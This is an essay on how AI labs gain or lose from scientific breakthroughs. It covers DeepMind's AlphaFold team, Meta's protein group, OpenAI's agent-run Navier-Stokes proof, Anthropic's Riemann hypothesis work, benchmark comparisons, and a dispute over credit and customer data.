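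### A finished job or a change of priorities

Protein scientists were mostly relaxed about the end of the AlphaFold team. John Moult, co-founder of the CASP contest, told Scientific American that the news was "not surprising", because DeepMind had chosen a problem with a clear endpoint. "They did it," he said. "What's the next mission?" Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose earlier research helped make AlphaFold possible, said she would have done the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?"

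The contest results support them, at least for single proteins, where accuracy had hardly improved since 2022. A large team that stayed on that problem would have had little left to improve. Harder problems remain, such as predicting how drugs bind, but Isomorphic is working on that one and has a commercial reason to do so.

The less flattering explanation is that DeepMind gave up science to compete in chatbots and coding. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science research, lent this some support when he told the Financial Times that DeepMind had spent nine years on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, and that "the strategy has evolved". It now also builds Gemini-based systems that help scientists with many kinds of problems and may eventually do parts of their work. DeepMind attributed the moves to changing scientific priorities, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队*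 (2026).

Money may have mattered as well. Scientific American reports that Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription business Every, made a similar point about the August reshuffle. He wrote that Google needed to catch up in coding, while Hassabis cared more about other research that mattered less to competition at the time.

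AlphaFold no longer needed a large team because its job was finished, and competition explains why its leader moved to Code Strike instead of another problem in biology. Some of the team moved to fusion, enzymes and genomics, so the claim that DeepMind abandoned science goes too far. DeepMind has not published how many researchers went to science and how many went to Gemini, and those numbers would help settle the argument more than any quotation.

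### Meta's protein team

Something similar but harsher happened at Meta in 2023, when the company cut its protein group of about a dozen scientists during mass layoffs. The group had built ESMFold, a fast but less accurate rival to AlphaFold 2. That August, the Financial Times reported that Meta was moving away from pure research towards AI that could make money.

After Meta let the group go, Alexander Rives, who had led it, and several colleagues founded a start-up called EvolutionaryScale. In June 2024 they announced a new protein model, ESM3, and $142 million from investors including Amazon and Nvidia's venture arm. Biohub, the research organisation funded by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Priscilla Chan, took over the start-up in November 2025 and made Rives its head of science.

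Meta had more reason than Google to think that its protein researchers could help with chatbots, because they had trained large Transformers to build ESMFold, which relied on a language model. Meta let them go anyway, and the same summer it released Llama 2, one of the most widely used open language models of its time. This suggests that Meta did not need them to build language models.

The comparison also makes Google's losses look smaller. Meta had no drug company to move its scientists to, and it ended the project. Alphabet had Isomorphic, several other science projects and Gemini, and about three-quarters of the AlphaFold authors were still with DeepMind or one of its sister companies in July 2026. Nelson argued that a large company with many lines of business can find uses for unexpected discoveries. Such a company can also find new work for a team that has finished its job.

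### What Google keeps

A company keeps its code, its data, its trained models and its patents when people leave. It also keeps their know-how if somebody who stays has learned it. Suppose each member of a team has a 25% chance of leaving. A skill that only one person has then has a 25% chance of disappearing. If three people share the skill and decide independently, the chance that all of them go is much lower:

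0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 1.6%

But people often don't decide independently whether to leave. Jumper, Adler and Pritzel all went to the same company, and the founders of Discovery Loop left on the same day. Friends follow each other, and a new employer may ask its first hire whom to recruit next. So know-how shared by a tight group is less safe than the calculation suggests.

Some skills are also worth more inside Google than outside. Knowing the quirks of Google's TPUs and internal software is less useful at a company that uses other systems. Anthropic rents many TPUs, though, so this gives Google less protection against losing engineers than it used to. By contrast, knowing how to lead a research team or judge a promising experiment is useful anywhere. AlphaFold's researchers probably gained more of these general skills, since most of the system's specialised parts apply only to molecules.

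Gemini 4 Argon is an early but weak test of how much Google lost. It matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one broad index less than two months after Dean and Vinyals left. But Google had started training Gemini 4 by 22 July, so people who later left had probably helped plan it. Any damage would show up in models that Google began after August.

Google could lose its lead without losing any skills, because a lead depends on rivals lacking them. If Jumper teaches Anthropic's researchers something that his former colleagues in London also know, Google still has that skill but no longer has it to itself. Arrow's point about staff moving between firms applies especially strongly here, since three people can take years of experience with them and California, where Google and Anthropic are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

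### Whether prestige attracts more people than it loses

Once a breakthrough becomes famous, rivals can more easily tell who deserves the credit. The Nobel Prize made this worse for Google, because the Academy gives it to individuals and not to companies. Anthropic now employs the man who led the work on AlphaFold, though Google can always say that it built the system.

Fame therefore makes a researcher more expensive to keep. Suppose a researcher is worth $10 million a year to any leading laboratory, but only his employer knows this, so it can pay him $3 million and come out $7 million ahead. Once he wins a major prize, rivals will offer him up to $10 million, and his employer loses that $7 million gain whether it matches the offer or lets him go.

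The same prize makes other people easier to hire. If young scientists will accept $200,000 a year less to work at a laboratory that wins Nobel Prizes, hiring 35 of them makes up the $7 million. These figures are invented, but DeepMind already had about 1,000 staff in 2020, so 35 is a small number for a company its size. A company can easily save enough on salaries to come out ahead financially, even as it loses its most famous people.

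There is little evidence on hiring. Constantin cites unnamed "industry analyses" for the claim that about 11 engineers move from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who goes the other way. That ratio depends on how many people each company employs. If 110 out of 5,500 DeepMind engineers moved to Anthropic and 10 out of 1,000 Anthropic engineers moved to DeepMind, the ratio would be 11 to 1, but a DeepMind engineer would be only twice as likely to switch. Anthropic was also growing quickly and hiring widely. Still, the ratio suggests that AlphaFold's prestige did not give DeepMind an advantage over Anthropic in hiring engineers.

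Jumper's career shows that prestige is not the only way to find talent. DeepMind hired him before AlphaFold had any results and gave him a team almost at once. It offered him an ambitious problem and the freedom to work on it. Scientists who want the same thing now may find Kohli's new strategy less attractive, because building tools around Gemini is a vaguer goal than predicting a protein's shape, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar work.

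## When the breakthrough comes from the model that is sold

AlphaFold does only one job, so a company impressed by its results in 2020 could not buy it to write software or answer customers' emails. The best-known scientific results of 2026 came from general-purpose models that AI companies sell, or from close relatives of those models. Training that helps one of these models prove a theorem may also help it find a bug in a program.

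A company can also publish this kind of result without giving away what it sells. DeepMind gave away AlphaFold 2 itself, but when OpenAI solved a famous problem about fluids in September 2026, it published the proof and kept the model. Rivals can read the proof but learn little from it about how to build the model. A theorem earns almost nothing by itself, so its commercial value depends on whether customers take it as a sign that the model will be good at their own work.

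### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

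OpenAI published an answer, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, on 8 September 2026. The paper describes a vortex that stretches into a thin strand and spins ever faster as it shrinks, while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof came with a version in the proof-checking language Lean.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) confirmed that the OpenAI model behind the solution was not for sale. OpenAI had been training it only since 28 August and considered it much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model. The new model's best pass rate on a selected set of open mathematical problems was nearly 48%, almost three times Astra's, according to Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026).

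OpenAI ran many copies of the model as agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. The work went as follows:

- On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluids stay smooth and others looked for a blow-up.
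- Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, found a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction).
- Staff decided that Navier–Stokes now looked the most promising, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution.
- Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
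- On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 found the proof.
- GPT-6 Astra, which customers can use, spent another 17 hours putting the proof into Lean and checking it.

The staff acted more like research managers than mathematicians. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, said the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics, according to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. But the staff probably saved a lot of time by choosing the problem and moving ideas between groups. The agents also benefited from earlier human work. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that the proof follows a strategy closely related to one by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

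Few customers could have afforded to do the same, even with access to the model. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they tried, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public price, or $50 per million. At that price, the Navier–Stokes part comes to:

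130,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $6.5 million

This estimate is rough because the unreleased model has no public price and the figure excludes the text that the agents read. It is consistent with what OpenAI's executives told reporters, that the solution cost "millions of dollars" (Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026)). OpenAI does not intend to claim the $1 million prize, which would not have covered the cost.

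### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It states that the important points where a certain function equals zero all lie on one line. In August 2026 an unreleased research version of Claude proved that at least 67.2% of these points do, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

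On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, released a full proof that he had found "working with Claude", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. He estimated that it was more than 250,000 pages long. The Lean version had 17 million lines, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. A version posted five days after the first had only 76,000 lines.

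Alpöge seems to have contributed more of the mathematics than OpenAI's staff did. He guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Working alongside a model, as he did, is also much closer to how a scientist would use a product than running 10,000 agents is.

It is less clear whether a customer could have done it. Harrison Dupré's report doesn't specify which version of Claude was used, and Anthropic's staff can use models that the public cannot.

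### How close these models are to the ones on sale

Customers could use the models behind some other results of 2026. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in July to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about polynomials. OpenAI's public GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a 50-year-old claim about networks. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the model finished in one hour, though its prompt required it to spend at least eight before giving up.

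| Result | Model | Could customers use it? | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture disproved | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | The question |
| Cycle Double Cover Conjecture proved | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Yes | The question and some encouragement |
| Fermat's Last Theorem translated into Lean | Internal Claude model | No, but Claude Fable 5.1 is roughly comparable | The original proof, from the 1990s |
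| Navier–Stokes problem solved | Internal OpenAI model | No | Choice of problem, and management of the agents |
| Riemann hypothesis proved | Claude, version unclear | Unclear | Guidance on the approach |

A customer who chose Astra because of Navier–Stokes would therefore have bought a weaker model than the one that found the proof. OpenAI was partly advertising future models, since it wrote that it wanted people to know "what to expect from upcoming models". Even so, the model that found the proof is much closer to what OpenAI sells than AlphaFold is to a chatbot.

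These results did not set one company apart for long. Anthropic had the Jacobian result in July, OpenAI had Navier–Stokes in September, and Anthropic had the Riemann hypothesis in November. Also on 20 November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's result, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released a proof, produced with heavy use of AI, that a Navier–Stokes blow-up can happen with no outside force.

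### Hard mathematics and paid work

Two tests give buyers some idea of whether a model that excels at mathematics will also do well on an ordinary project. FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, consists of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game development.

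| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve a research-level problem | Complete a project that a client paid for |
| Counts as a success | The right answer | Work at least as good as a professional's |
| Best score when it was introduced | About 5% (July 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) |
| GPT-6 Astra's score | 97.6% | About 21% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the mathematics score to 98%. Anthropic published the freelance score in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, and Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, scored about 21%.

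Astra's two scores differ so much partly because a freelance project has many ways to go wrong. A mathematics problem in this test has one final answer. A client who orders an animated advertisement needs the right length, legible text, matching sound and a file that opens. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 92.5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them is:

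0.925²⁰ ≈ 21%

If the model improves to 95.7% on each requirement, the chance of meeting them all doubles to about 42%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a small gain in reliability could produce a gap like the one between Astra and Fable 5.2. That gain might be worth more to a business than any theorem the model could prove.

The two percentages measure different things, and either test could have been made easier or harder, so they don't show that Astra is four or five times better at mathematics than at paid work. The comparison is also weak evidence of how Astra and Fable 5.2 differ in mathematics, because Epoch AI has declared Tier 4 saturated, which means it can no longer separate the best models. Anthropic, which published the freelance scores, competes with OpenAI. Astra does well on some other tests of office work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0,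 a test of using a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor.

The scores show that a model with near-perfect results in hard mathematics can still be unreliable at freelance work, and that both abilities improved greatly in little more than a year. A customer could reasonably take a famous proof as a sign that AI models in general are about to become more useful, but it is a poor guide to which company's model to buy.

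### Little sign of extra sales

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported revenue from these proofs. ChatGPT gained users between July and the autumn of 2026, but OpenAI also released Astra in that period, and a better assistant is more useful to most people than a theorem about fluids. Gemini also grew in those months, although Google had not solved a Millennium problem.

OpenAI's marketing suggests it thinks customers care more about a model's ability to use a computer than its ability in mathematics. The announcement of Astra has one sentence on mathematics near the top, then describes at length how the model uses a computer. The examples include filling in a tax form, looking for an apartment and finding low-carb snacks.

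There is no clear effect on hiring or valuations either. John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic a month before the Jacobian result. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to impress investors as well as customers. But investors were also watching its revenue, spending and other products, and nobody has separated the effect of one proof from the effects of these other factors.

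Scientists are the customers most likely to care about a scientific breakthrough, and all three companies want them. Anthropic has Claude Science for biologists, and Google has Deep Think and its AI co-scientist. OpenAI advertises Astra for science, among other uses, and sells it through ChatGPT, its API and Amazon's cloud. But scientists are a small market for ordinary subscriptions. If all three million researchers who have used AlphaFold's database paid for ChatGPT, they would add only about 3% to its 100 million paying users.

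Large research projects could bring in more revenue from each customer. Anthropic used a team of agents to translate Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which took a little under two weeks and about six billion output tokens. At Astra's price, those tokens would cost $300,000. Few mathematics departments could pay this, but a drug company could if it expected a useful result. Such companies also have the most valuable secrets, so they have to trust the supplier with their unpublished work.

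### A supplier that can compete with its customers

Tristan Buckmaster was the kind of scientist OpenAI would want as a customer. He and Alpöge had worked for almost a year on problems close to Navier–Stokes, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On 15 August they found a blow-up in the Euler equations with a smooth external force, and OpenAI started its own project 17 days later.

Buckmaster made his complaint public on 8 September. He questioned whether OpenAI had pursued this line of research because it had heard about their progress, and whether it had trained its model on the drafts they put into Codex. He did not claim to know that it had, and wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything," as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. He also alleged that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed from authorship because he worked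 for Anthropic, and that when Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. Bubeck says he never tried to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, and only thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said everyone involved had acted with integrity.

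OpenAI first wrote that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The next evening it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. Those two months cover the August breakthrough but not the earlier drafts.

The public evidence does not show that OpenAI used the drafts. Buckmaster was suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else trying to produce a blow-up with a smooth outside force. But the official problem statement includes that option, and OpenAI says it gave its agents every version of the problem. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work on such forces, which Buckmaster and Alpöge built on, was also public. As TNW notes, no independent process has tested either side's account of their private conversations.

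Both sides agree that rumours about Anthropic's models prompted the project, as Altman confirmed. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. This could worry customers even if OpenAI never touched the drafts, because a contract that stops a supplier from reading their files can't stop it from hearing that a problem is solvable. In Teece's terms, computing power was the complementary asset, and OpenAI had far more of it than the two mathematicians did.

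A customer's protection also depends on the contract. Axios reports that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. Live Science found it unclear which terms covered Buckmaster.

A small risk can matter a great deal to a company with a valuable secret. Suppose a drug company has an unpublished molecule worth $1 billion and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that using an outside model will help a competitor develop it first. Its expected loss is $1 million, which could easily be more than it pays for the model. The company would then have good reason to demand stronger guarantees or to avoid using the model for that molecule.

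Some large companies are already doing this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* appeared six days after Buckmaster's complaint, but it traces the concerns to a June policy change that let Anthropic keep data from customers using its Fable model. Anthropic says it keeps the data only to detect misuse. The restrictions are therefore evidence that customers worry about their data, not that the Navier–Stokes dispute drove them away.

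The dispute probably hurt OpenAI's standing among mathematicians. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter on 11 September. The letter criticised AI laboratories for putting competitive speed ahead of verification and proper credit. AlphaFold had mostly brought DeepMind goodwill from scientists, at least until the argument over AlphaFold 3's code.

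Changing supplier would not remove the conflict of interest. A mathematician who switched to Claude would be buying from a company whose staff work on the same kinds of problem. Anthropic employs Alpöge, although Buckmaster describes their work as a personal collaboration. Drug companies that use Gemini are in a similar position, because Google's sister company Isomorphic Labs also designs drugs.
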